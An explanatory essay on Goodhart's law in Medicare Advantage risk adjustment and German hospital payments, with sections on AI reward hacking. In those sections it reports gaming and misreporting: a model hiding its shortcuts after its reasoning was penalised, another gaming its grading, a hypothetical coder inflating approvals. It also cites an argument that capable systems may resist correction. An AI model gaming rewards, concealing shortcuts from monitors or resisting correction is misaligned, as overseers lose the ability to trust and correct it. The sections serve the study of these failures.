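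A general improvement in record-keeping should have affected both sets of codes, so the difference probably reflects the payments. Doctors, not insurers, enter these diagnoses, so the insurers had to influence the doctors, and Bauhoff and colleagues conclude that they did. The effect is smaller than the roughly 17 per cent by which coding raised Medicare Advantage scores in 2023, but the two figures measure different things.

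German hospitals are a more surprising case, because the measure is a weight in grams. Since 2003 they have received a fixed sum for each newborn, which depends partly on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds. In 2010 the average payment was €27,205 for a baby of 1,250 to 1,499 grams and €13,848 for one of 1,500 to 1,999 grams. A hospital could gain over €13,000 by recording 1,490 grams instead of 1,510.

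Jürges and Köberlein (2013), in *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat*, studied official records of German births from 1996 to 2010. They estimate that in the first eight years of the new system, hospitals moved about 12,000 babies into a lower weight class and received nearly €115 million extra, about €9,600 per baby. Babies lose about 5 per cent of their weight in the first few days, so an auditor cannot check a birth weight afterwards, even though it sounds harder to dispute than a diagnosis.

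Doctors and midwives were more likely to record a false weight for babies who were in poor health for their size and would therefore cost more to treat. In those cases the false weight may have brought the payment closer to the real cost, so gaming a proxy does not always make it a less accurate measure.

The same payment system has a threshold that could encourage harmful treatment, which is worse than false records. For some babies, 121 hours on a ventilator instead of 120 can raise the insurer's payment by about €20,000, and longer ventilation increases the risk of serious infection. Jürges and Köberlein could not tell from their data whether hospitals responded to this threshold.

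### Four ways a proxy can fail

These cases involve different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and each has a counterpart in risk scoring.

| Variant | What happens | An example from risk scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing cases with a high proxy also picks out cases where the measurement error is high | A hospital offers extra care to last year's costliest patients, some of whom just had an unlucky year |
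| Extremal | Optimisation leads to unusual cases, where the old relationship no longer holds | CMS's formula underpredicts costs for people with seven or more paying conditions |
| Causal | The person using the measure intervenes and breaks its link with the goal | An insurer fixes the length of nursing stays, so the length no longer reflects need |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal responds to the measure | Insurers add codes, or attract members who cost less than their scores predict |

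Extremal failure can come from a formula that is too simple or from a change in how the world works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A formula that mostly adds up separate conditions may work well for people with two or three conditions but fail for frail people whose illnesses worsen one another. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

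In the causal case, a measure can fail without anyone misunderstanding it or acting in bad faith. Normally a patient's need determines her care, and her care determines the length of stay on her record. If an insurer gives every patient exactly 20 days, the record will show 20 days both for someone who needed 11 and for someone who needed 29, so the insurer's own rule has removed the information about patients' needs from its data.

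Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant further, in a way that separates upcoding from favourable selection. They use the term "cobra effect", which comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them. In the normal cobra effect, someone finds another way to produce what is being measured. Breeding cobras produced dead snakes without making the streets safer. Similarly, a chart review can produce diagnosis codes without anyone getting sicker.

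In a "non-causal" cobra effect, people respond to an incentive by selecting cases. An insurer does this when it attracts the cheaper patients among those with a given code, such as people whose cancer is in remission. Every code may be correct, in which case an audit of medical records would find nothing wrong.

### How much of a gain is real

The regressional variant has a simple formula. Let G be how far a person is above average on the target, and N the random error in measuring it. The proxy is

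M = G + N

Suppose G and N are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with averages of 0. If M is high, G and N are probably both high, so part of the apparent gain is error.

To find how much, take the remainder G − kM, where k is some fraction. Because G and N are independent, the covariance of G with M is just the variance of G. The covariance of the remainder with M is therefore

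Var(G) − k × (Var(G) + Var(N))

which is zero if

k = Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(N))

Normal variables like these are independent if their covariance is zero. With this k, the remainder therefore averages 0 whatever the value of M, and so

expected target gain = k × proxy gain

The fraction k is the target's share of the proxy's variance, and it equals the square of the correlation between target and proxy. If that correlation is 0.9, the target's gain is 81 per cent of the proxy's.

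Suppose a hospital wants patients with persistently high costs for a programme, and half the variance in yearly costs is persistent and half is luck. The average cost is $10,000, and the hospital picks patients who cost $50,000 last year. Their costs were $40,000 above average, but only half of that excess is expected to persist, so their expected cost the next year is $30,000. Even if the programme does nothing, costs will fall by $20,000 per patient, and the hospital may credit the programme with the saving. Real costs do not follow a bell curve, so the figure would differ.

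Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows k can allow for it in advance. CMS's regression in effect does this for spending. Its predictions lie closer to the average than actual costs do, and in traditional Medicare they are about right for large groups. But insurers' searches make recorded illness vary more without making patients sicker, so a correction based on older records will be too small.

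With normally distributed errors, k is always positive, so selecting people with a higher proxy gives a higher target on average, however strict the selection. Optimisation does harm only if something other than these errors goes wrong.

### When more optimisation does harm

The proxy may omit something valuable. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI system maximises an objective that includes only some of them. They give conditions under which continued optimisation eventually makes the person worse off, without limit.

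Suppose a clinic's nurses have 10 hours a day to divide between documentation, which the clinic measures, and follow-up calls, which it doesn't. Let the value to patients be the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each.

| Hours on documentation | Hours on follow-up | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

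More documentation helps at first because the nurses were documenting too little. After five hours it does more harm than good, although the clinic's measure keeps improving.

The unlimited harm depends on the logarithm, which makes a complete lack of follow-up infinitely bad. If value were the sum of the square roots instead, it would rise from 4.24 to 4.47 and then fall to 3.16 once there was no follow-up. The patients would still be worse off than at the start, but the damage would have a limit.

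Large errors can also make optimisation harmful, even if the proxy leaves nothing out. Suppose a regulator rates 1,000 medical groups from 0 to 100 for quality of care, and true quality is spread evenly over that range. A data error adds 1,000 points to the ratings of ten random groups, and the other ratings are accurate.

| Groups the regulator chooses | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 |
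| Top 500 | 75 |
| Top 100 | 91 |
| Top 20 | 75 |
| Top 10 | 50 |

Choosing the top 100 works very well because most of them really are good, but the top ten are all errors, so choosing them is no better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if further optimisation stops helping and "strong" if it does harm. With normally distributed errors, the link between proxy and target among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. The link can turn negative if the target has an upper limit and the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

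Their rule of thumb for the heavy-tailed case is that somebody using a proxy with correlation ρ should not select a smaller fraction of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

By this rule, even a correlation of 0.9 justifies picking only about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 justifies picking the top 14 per cent, and safely picking the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The danger depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the target. If the extreme target values are sufficiently more common, the proxy remains an excellent guide.

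El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The measure used to choose among them underestimated this drift. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the highest true score. They warn that a test on fixed data cannot reveal such a failure, because the algorithm changes the people it serves.

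Rare, enormous errors have a fairly small effect on an insurer's total payment, because it is a sum over all members. They have a larger effect on a hospital that picks a few patients from the top of a list. The evidence on home visits in Medicare Advantage looks more like the weak form of Goodhart's law than the strong one, because the visits seem to have added diagnoses without reducing other care.

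### From reward models to current AI systems

Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models to imitate a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. They then optimised answers for the proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

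In one of their methods, the system writes many answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The gain in gold score is then approximately

d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants estimated from the experiment. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from these curves because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. More capable systems might do so, and the pattern could then no longer hold.

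Later theoretical work has tried to establish when the peak will come. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approach to errors that depend on the target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the peak in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They think the strong form of the law is plausibly the default. That claim goes further than the theorems, which imply harm only for particular combinations of target and error. But their argument that the peak cannot be located in advance is hard to dismiss, because developers seldom know how the errors behave in cases they have not yet seen.

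### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show the problem in a language model trained with a deliberately poor reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. They then tested it on 320 new questions.

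| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Its responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. The model filled the space with legal prose, and the yes or no that was supposed to come at the end got cut off. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The last row of the table is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy among those answered fell from 54 to 20 per cent,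 so it is unclear whether the model could still reason about the law.

They also prove that under a reward like this, a model's reward doesn't fall if it leaves out the answer and keeps the rest of its text the same. Similarly, Medicare's payment for a diagnosis does not depend on treatment.

A simple check of the citations did not show whether the cases existed. It found only that every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses looked structurally plausible. The audit of UnitedHealth's home visits had a comparable limitation, because it did not assess whether the diagnoses were clinically valid.

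Sahoo and Shenk chose a bad reward on purpose, so their result shows how a model can fail, but not how often commercial models do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that is closer to ordinary development. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

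Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the open ones would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Medicare auditors face a similar risk. If they check only whether a note supports a code, an insurer can pass the audit by getting doctors to write fuller notes, even if the diagnoses are no more accurate.

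### Who optimises, and whether anyone wants the result

In AI training, an algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward, and the developer usually does not want the behaviour that results. Google, for example, did not set out to make a model conceal its shortcuts. In Medicare Advantage, managers buy chart reviews because they want higher risk scores. Goodhart's banks fall somewhere in between, because they wanted more deposits and distorted the Bank of England's preferred statistic as a side effect.

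This difference affects how far the optimisation goes. German doctors and midwives could falsify birth weights with almost no risk of getting caught, but they did it more often for babies who needed expensive care. Kaiser Permanente also codes less than the formula would reward. People and companies may hold back for reasons such as professional ethics or reputation, but these don't affect a program that ranks charts only by expected revenue unless its designers include them.

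### Whether the proxy's owner can respond

An AI developer usually controls both the reward and the system that optimises it, so it can stop training, change the reward and start again. Sahoo and Shenk's whole training run took about four hours on one processor. CMS controls the payment formula but not the insurers. V28 took about three years to go from publication to full use, and insurers can lobby against a change and plan around it before it takes full effect.

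Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people do better if they can update the proxy as optimisation proceeds. This helps only if they can see that things are going wrong, which is easier for CMS than for many AI developers because traditional Medicare provides a comparison group with much less financial pressure on coding. That group is a little like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A developer who wants to count the shortcuts a model doesn't mention has to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

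AI systems might also come to resist correction, which would make them more comparable to an industry. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation would favour such resistance in capable systems, because restrictions tend to lower a system's score. The evidence from Google is mixed. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

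### What the law forbids

Jürges and Köberlein distinguish legal, semi-legal and illegal upcoding in German hospitals. Adding a real condition that raises treatment costs is legal. Switching a patient's main and secondary diagnoses to increase the payment is semi-legal, and adding a condition not in the medical record is illegal.

These distinctions concern whether the record is true and have little to do with whether the patient benefits. A Medicare Advantage insurer can lawfully receive $1,968 for Mr Smith's obesity without ever offering him treatment for it. AI researchers' definition of specification gaming covers both honest and deceptive behaviour.

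When a model exploits its reward, liability falls on the people and companies that use it, and no law makes the exploit an offence by the model itself. An insurer whose software submits false codes cannot escape liability simply by choosing not to check them, because the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge.

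### Faithful tools and systems that game their own objectives

Software that ranks charts by expected revenue does what the insurer bought it to do. If it finds Mr Smith's morbid obesity and his record supports the code, it has not gamed its specification. The insurer's aim conflicts with the purpose of Medicare, and would do so even if clerks searched the charts by hand. Making the software follow its instructions more faithfully would probably turn up more codes, but it would not help patients.

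To game its own objective, the software has to score well in a way its user does not want. An AI scribe that leaves out the word "might" may simply have made a mistake. It would be gaming its objective if its training had rewarded notes that support more codes, while the doctor wanted an accurate record.

Suppose an insurer wants only diagnoses that the medical record supports. It trains a program to suggest diagnosis codes and rewards the program each time a human coder approves one. The program suggests 100 supported codes and 200 unsupported ones.

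| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supported codes approved | 90 | 90 |
| Unsupported codes approved | 20 | 100 |
| Total approved, which the program's reward counts | 110 | 190 |

If the program learns to word its suggestions more confidently, its reward rises by 73 per cent without adding any correct codes. The insurer has 80 more false codes on file and faces the legal risk they create. The program has gamed the insurer's objective, and the false codes also cost Medicare money. None of the experiments described here gave an AI agent medical records and a billing target, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

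The insurer might not mind the 80 extra false codes, since they would bring in $160,000 at $2,000 each. At the old audit rates, it would expect to repay about 40 cents per false code, or about $32 in total. If the insurer discovered the problem and left the program alone, the specification gaming would become its policy, an example of Kerr's third cause, hypocrisy.

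## What each proposed remedy fixes and what it leaves open

An insurer that expects to repay only 40 cents of the $2,000 it receives for a false code has little reason to look for errors. Stricter audits could change that, but a correct code would still pass even if the patient got no treatment as a result. Other remedies change which diagnoses count, use information from someone other than the insurer, or pay directly for better health. These all rely on a new measure that insurers or doctors could learn to influence.

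### Equal weights for mild and severe diabetes

Before V28, diabetes with chronic complications had a weight of 0.302 for an older person living at home without Medicaid, and diabetes without complications had one of 0.105. The difference was worth roughly $2,000 a year to a plan like Mr Smith's. For the plan to get that money, a doctor only had to write that a patient's numb feet or kidney disease came from his diabetes. In V28, CMS constrained the regression so that both diagnoses have the same weight, 0.166.

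Insurers therefore gain nothing by moving a patient from the milder code to the more severe one. But they gain more than before by finding diabetes in a patient who had no diabetes code, because the weight for an uncomplicated case has risen from 0.105 to 0.166.

Equal weights also bring back insurers' incentive to select healthier members. Suppose complicated diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, uncomplicated diabetes adds $1,000, and the two are equally common. A single payment of $2,000 matches the average added cost, but an insurer gains $1,000 on each uncomplicated case and loses $1,000 on each complicated one.

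V28 as a whole halved the gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare risk scores in 2024, but CMS also removed some diagnoses, so that result does not show how much the diabetes weights contributed.

### Leaving out diagnoses with no visit behind them

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that an insurer has not linked to a visit. This is meant to reconnect diagnoses with actual care. CMS (2026) estimated in January that the change would reduce payments by about 1.5 per cent.

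The estimate looks about right. It comes to $8 billion on total payments of $537 billion. MedPAC attributes $24 billion of payments in 2023 to diagnoses found only in chart reviews, and about a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added came from unlinked chart reviews, which also gives about $8 billion.

In the same document, CMS expects average risk scores in Medicare Advantage to rise by 2.45 per cent in 2027 because of the underlying trend in coding. One year of that growth would more than cancel the saving.

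Insurers can also recover some of the lost money. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members, each with one unlinked diagnosis worth $2,000, for a total of $2 million. It links 400 of the diagnoses to real visits and keeps $800,000. It then sends a nurse to the other 600 members at $300 a visit, and she confirms half of their diagnoses. The visits cost $180,000 and recover $600,000. Medicare saves $600,000 instead of $2 million, and the insurer has spent $180,000 on visits that may not have treated anyone.

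The new measure counts diagnoses that are linked to a visit, but a visit is only weak evidence of treatment. A stricter rule would ignore every diagnosis found only in a chart review, whether or not it is linked to a visit. In 2021, Meyers and Trivedi proposed excluding chart-review diagnoses, as Kaur and colleagues note. Excluding them would also penalise insurers whose doctors treated a condition but left it off the claim.

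The change will affect some companies much more than others. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive considers UnitedHealth the most exposed per member. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, asks CMS to phase in its risk adjustment changes from 2028 in its *Comment Letter CY2027 Advance Notice with Wakely Reports*. The letter says that premiums rose by an average of 24 per cent in 2026 and that 2.9 million people lost their plans because insurers withdrew from their areas. A delay could spare members some disruption, but it would give insurers more time to attach visits to their diagnoses.

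### Asking doctors which codes to trust

CMS already leaves out diagnoses that it considers too vague or too easy to inflate. Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, found that leaving out more of them can reduce predictive accuracy by only a tiny amount.

The researchers used insurance claims from 35 million Americans under 65 and sorted about 72,000 diagnosis codes into some 3,000 groups. Small panels of doctors and policy experts then scored each group from 0 to 5 by how worried they would be if it affected payment. Twelve per cent of the groups scored 4 or 5, which meant moderate to serious concern.

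An algorithm called Diagnostic Cost Group then built the formula from the remaining codes. It works through 218 families of related diseases, starting with the most expensive diagnoses. In the first round it finds those that add more than $50,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and it lowers that threshold in later rounds. Once a patient is in an expensive group, the algorithm drops her less serious diagnoses in the same family. If she has a code for asthma, for example, it drops a code for a cough but not one for diabetes. Finally, it removes any group with a negative or statistically insignificant weight.

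The researchers compared several versions with the formula that the government uses for the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act.

| Formula | R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing marketplace formula | 0.428 | $5,227 |
| New algorithm, only codes that raised no concern | 0.469 | $4,520 |
| New algorithm, without codes scored 4 or 5 | 0.535 | $4,114 |
| New algorithm, all scores allowed | 0.539 | $4,112 |

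Removing the most worrying codes reduced R-squared by only 0.004, presumably because other diagnoses carried most of the same information. The algorithm also predicted costs much more accurately for people with rare diseases. For those with a diagnosis rarer than one in 10,000, the marketplace formula underpredicted annual costs by $1,927, while the algorithm overpredicted them by $73.

These figures cannot be compared with the R-squared of about 0.11 for Medicare's formula, because Andriola and colleagues capped each person's costs at $250,000 and predicted costs in the same year as the diagnoses, which is far easier than predicting the next year's. They also did not test how insurers would respond. Their formula would depend on experts' opinions about which codes insurers could inflate, and those opinions could soon be out of date if software made other codes easier to find.

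The algorithm would also make many more diagnoses count towards insurers' payments. The marketplace formula uses only 14 per cent of diagnosis codes, and the researchers think a formula could safely include many more. This would make payments more precise, but it would give insurers more codes to look for.

### Why a code that is easy to inflate may be worth keeping

Andriola's panels judged each group of diagnoses separately. Kaur and colleagues show that this is generally not the best way to choose, because the value of keeping one diagnosis depends on which others are in the formula.

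The earlier model with a single measure of illness shows why removing a measure can be a mistake. If *K* is 10, insurers can inflate the measure very easily. The best weight is then 0.16, which gives an excess error of 0.77, compared with 1.00 if CMS drops the measure. Some weight is always better than none in this model, because a very small weight captures some real differences in illness but gives insurers hardly any reason to inflate their reports.

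Removal can make sense when CMS cannot set every weight separately. Kaur and colleagues study ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights by penalising large ones. A single setting controls the penalty for the whole formula, so the method cannot single out the weights that insurers exploit most.

Suppose two unrelated measures of illness each have a true weight of 1. The table gives the lowest excess error CMS can achieve in each case without a flat deduction.

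| | Keep both, shrink weights equally | Drop one | Set each weight separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cannot be inflated, the other has *K* = 10 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Both have *K* = 10 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.63 |

In the first row, shrinking both weights to control the unreliable measure loses most of the value of the reliable one, so CMS should drop the unreliable measure. In the second row, the same shrinkage suits both measures, and CMS does better by keeping them. So a diagnosis that is easy to inflate can belong in the formula if the others are about as easy to inflate.

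Dropping a diagnosis also adds less error if a more reliable measure can replace it. In one of the paper's examples, two measures have a correlation of 0.98, but only one is easy to inflate, and the regulator is unsure how easy. Keeping both and shrinking their weights can leave an excess error of up to 0.24. Dropping the easily inflated measure and shrinking its substitute's weight lowers that maximum to 0.17. Dropping it without shrinking the substitute's weight raises the maximum to 0.27, which is worse than keeping both.

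The researchers tested these ideas on 5,000 simulated people. The starting diagnoses came from the software in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026), which uses older Americans' answers to a national survey to generate realistic combinations of illnesses. Thirty of V28's 115 paying conditions occurred in this group. The researchers then added diagnoses to match the excess coding that Kronick and colleagues measured in Medicare Advantage.

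Kronick's team had proposed removing the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to coding intensity. Six of these groups occurred in the simulated data. The researchers' method, set to keep 25 of the 30 conditions, kept all six and dropped five others. After upcoding, its error was lower than that of the formula without the ten groups, and about 40 per cent lower than that of a ridge regression using all 30 conditions.

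The 40 per cent is not an improvement on CMS's own formula, because CMS does not use ridge regression. The upcoding was simulated, and the researchers assumed that V28's published weights were the true costs of each disease and that insurers would respond as their model predicts. Real insurers could respond differently and would have years to adapt, while the simulation covers a single round. The result is a good argument against removing diagnoses automatically, but it does not yet give CMS a formula it could adopt.

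To use the method, CMS would need to know how easily insurers can inflate each code. Kaur and colleagues suggest that audits or tighter reporting rules could help by making codes about equally hard to inflate.

### Asking patients how ill they are

As long as insurers supply the diagnoses, CMS has to guess how they will respond to each change in the formula. CMS could instead get health information from patients. Two 2025 proposals, one by McWilliams and colleagues and one by Bellerose and colleagues, would add survey data to risk adjustment.

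In one possible design, CMS would survey a random sample of each insurer's members, asking whether they can climb stairs, dress themselves and shop. It would use the answers to estimate how ill the insurer's members are on average. If the insurer's diagnosis codes implied much more illness than its members reported, CMS could pay that insurer less. Unlike the flat 5.9 per cent deduction, this reduction would vary between insurers.

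Mr Smith's insurer could no longer gain much from finding an old obesity code, because the code would not change his survey answers. Questions about daily life also measure health more directly than a list of diagnoses does. Questions about diseases would be less reliable, because if a nurse visits Mr Smith and tells him he has vascular disease, he will honestly report it.

Sampling error is a serious practical problem. If members' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.03. For an insurer with 50,000 members and an average payment of $12,000 a year per member, that error amounts to about $19 million a year. Surveying 10,000 members would cut it to about $6 million but cost much more. The survey would also miss people too ill to answer unless relatives answered for them.

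Insurers would also have new ways to influence the result. They could remind their sickest members to return the form, or encourage members to dwell on their difficulties. An insurer that helped its members walk again would report healthier members and receive less money, as it does under the present formula.

### Working out illness from the care people receive

CMS could also infer how ill people are from their prescriptions, procedures and hospital stays. A record of chemotherapy is much better evidence of active cancer than a code copied from an old chart. An insurer could not raise the payment it receives just by searching records, because somebody would have to provide the care.

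Some care costs far less than the payment a diagnosis brings. A diabetes code brings Mr Smith's plan about $1,757 a year. Suppose CMS instead inferred diabetes from a prescription for a drug that costs $40 a year. An insurer would gain about $1,700 whenever a doctor prescribed the drug to someone whose blood sugar was only slightly high. Inflated coding wastes public money, but unnecessary prescriptions could also cause side effects.

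Expensive treatments are safer signals, because an insurer loses money if extra care costs more than it adds to the payment. But they identify only people who already receive a lot of care, so Beth, who misses appointments, would again look healthier than Ann.

In November 2025, CMS proposed no change to the risk formula for 2027, but it asked the public how it might change risk adjustment and the quality bonus, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *CMS proposes 2027 Medicare Advantage Part D policies* (2025). The request does not commit CMS to any change. If CMS does move towards using treatment data, the choice of treatments will matter more than the accuracy of the model, because treatments that are cheap, common and easy to prescribe are the most open to overuse.

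### Finding the insurers that exaggerate most

If CMS keeps the diagnosis codes, it needs to know which insurers to check. Choosing those that report the most disease would be unfair to any insurer with unusually sick members. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two insurers, A and B. The last column shows what each would report if it had B's members.

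| | Members who have the disease | Members reported to have it | Reported if it had B's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| Insurer B | 12% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

B reports more disease, but A exaggerates three times as much. An auditor could see this from the last column. Nobody can observe what A would report for B's members, so the method estimates it. A model learns to use a person's characteristics and insurer to predict whether they will get a diagnosis code. The researchers then change the insurer in the data, leave everything else the same, and compare the predictions.

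The method ranks insurers but does not measure how much each one exaggerates. Chang and colleagues prove that measuring this from the data requires stronger assumptions.

In tests on simulated data with 20 insurers whose members differed greatly in health, seven audits chosen by the best version of the method caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 52 per cent, because exaggerated records need not look unusual. When the differences in health were greatest, auditing the insurers that reported the most disease was worse than choosing at random. But when all the insurers had similar members, the new method did no better than the search for unusual records.

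A test on real data was much less convincing. The researchers could not get private insurers' claims, so they ranked states by how readily doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the theory that the profit motive encourages upcoding. But only one of the five was statistically significant, and about five of 104 comparisons would reach that level by chance.

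The method also treats any difference in coding between similar patients as gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would rank as a bad offender.

### Using deaths to test whether diagnoses are real

In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) try to separate false reports from real differences in health. Their idea is that a real disease, unlike a false code, affects what happens to a patient later.

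Suppose that in traditional Medicare, 10 per cent of people without a certain disease die within a year, and 30 per cent of similar people with it do. An insurer reports the disease in 100 members, but 30 of them don't have it. Of the 70 real cases, 21 die, and of the 30 false ones, 3 die. The death rate among people with the code is therefore 24 per cent, only 14 percentage points higher than among people without it, where the full effect of the disease would be 20. The missing 6 points reveal the false codes:

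share of false codes = (20 − 14) ÷ 20 = 30 per cent

If the insurer prevents some cases, fewer members will have the disease, but those who do will still have a 20-point higher risk, so the estimate stays the same. In a simulation of loan applicants who lied about having a job, the method recovered the true rate of lying regardless of how many applicants had actually found work.

The researchers then studied people who had just moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. Doctors in traditional Medicare had little reason to exaggerate diagnoses, so the researchers could use these people's earlier diagnoses to compare similar people. The estimated share of false codes was close to zero for two diagnoses that did not affect payment, as it should be, and clearly above zero for two that did, malnutrition and cancer that has spread. Of five insurers examined separately, two had significantly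 high rates for the cancer code. CMS has since removed that malnutrition diagnosis from the formula in V28.

The method's estimates for the unpaid diagnoses were close to zero, which is good evidence for it because simpler methods failed that test. But the method can mistake mild cases for false ones. If the 30 members in the example had a real but early form of the disease that did not yet affect their risk of death, the estimate would still be 30 per cent. Better treatment could also look like misreporting, because it would lower the death rate among people who really were ill. Insurers say they find disease earlier and treat it better, so they could dispute the estimate on these grounds.

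The method works only for diseases that often kill. Zapzalka and colleagues left out diagnoses that raised the risk of death by less than 10 percentage points, because the estimates would be too uncertain. The method would therefore be of little use for checking Mr Smith's obesity code.

### Watching how quickly new codes appear

Most measures of coding intensity count diagnoses over a whole year, so they can miss a change in how quickly insurers record them. Enache and Rose also measure when each new diagnosis appears.

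Suppose an insurer and traditional Medicare both record a new diagnosis in 10 per cent of people during a year. The insurer records them all at the end of March, and traditional Medicare at the end of September. Their yearly counts are the same, but by the end of the year the insurer's members have had the code for an average of 0.9 months (10 per cent of nine months), compared with 0.3 months in traditional Medicare. A sudden increase in this gap after CMS changes the formula could show that insurers have found a new target.

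The method also accounts for under-coding in traditional Medicare. It checks how many people with a lasting condition no longer have a code for it the following year, which suggests how often doctors fail to record disease. In simulations, under-coding affected the new estimates much less than it affected a measure similar to MedPAC's demographic comparison. The researchers have tested the method only on simulated data, partly because no public records show which real diagnoses are false.

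An insurer that examines all its new members in January may be seeking higher payments or trying to treat patients early, so its speed doesn't show which motive it has.

If CMS used any of these methods to choose whom to audit, insurers would probably learn to evade them. They could spread new codes over the year, or add them mainly to frail members who were likely to die anyway. The second tactic would work against the test based on deaths if the earlier diagnoses did not fully reflect how frail those members were. It would therefore be safer for CMS to use these methods to choose audits than to use them instead of reading the records.

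### Making audits costly for insurers

The effect of an audit on an insurer depends on how likely the audit is and whether CMS extrapolates the error rate from its sample to all the insurer's members.

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 eligible members, CMS samples 201 of them, and the auditors recognise every false code in the sample. The expected repayment on one false code worth $2,000 is:

| | CMS audits 5% of contracts | CMS audits every contract |
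|---|---|---|
| Repayment for the sample only | $0.40 | $8 |
| Repayment extrapolated to all members | $100 | $2,000 |

Auditing every contract multiplies the expected repayment by 20, and extrapolation multiplies it by about 250. With both, an insurer gains nothing on average from a false code, but repayment alone would not make it lose money. If auditors missed a fifth of false codes, the insurer would still keep an average of $400 on each, unless it also had to pay a penalty.

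CMS announced in May 2025 that it would speed up its audits for payment years 2018 to 2024. *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost Medicare about $17 billion a year. CMS adjusted the plan after complaints about the workload, timing and lack of transparency, according to RISE's *CMS update*.

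In 2023, CMS adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation for payment years from 2018. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because of how CMS had adopted it. The government appealed and set out its case in *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026).

Part of the dispute concerns diagnosis coding errors in traditional Medicare. Suppose 100 people there have a certain code, but ten of them don't have the disease. If the disease adds $2,000 to a person's costs, the average extra cost of people with the code is $1,800, and this becomes the payment. An insurer with the same proportion of false codes receives $180,000 for 100 codes, which equals the extra cost of its 90 real cases. If CMS takes back $1,800 for each false code, the insurer ends up $18,000 short.

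Insurers have asked CMS to forgive errors up to the rate found in traditional Medicare. Their arithmetic is sound if the two programmes have similar error rates and auditors correct errors in only one. But an allowance would let insurers keep money for diagnoses that their own records do not support, and it is hard to establish how large it should be. CMS refused to include one in the 2023 rule.

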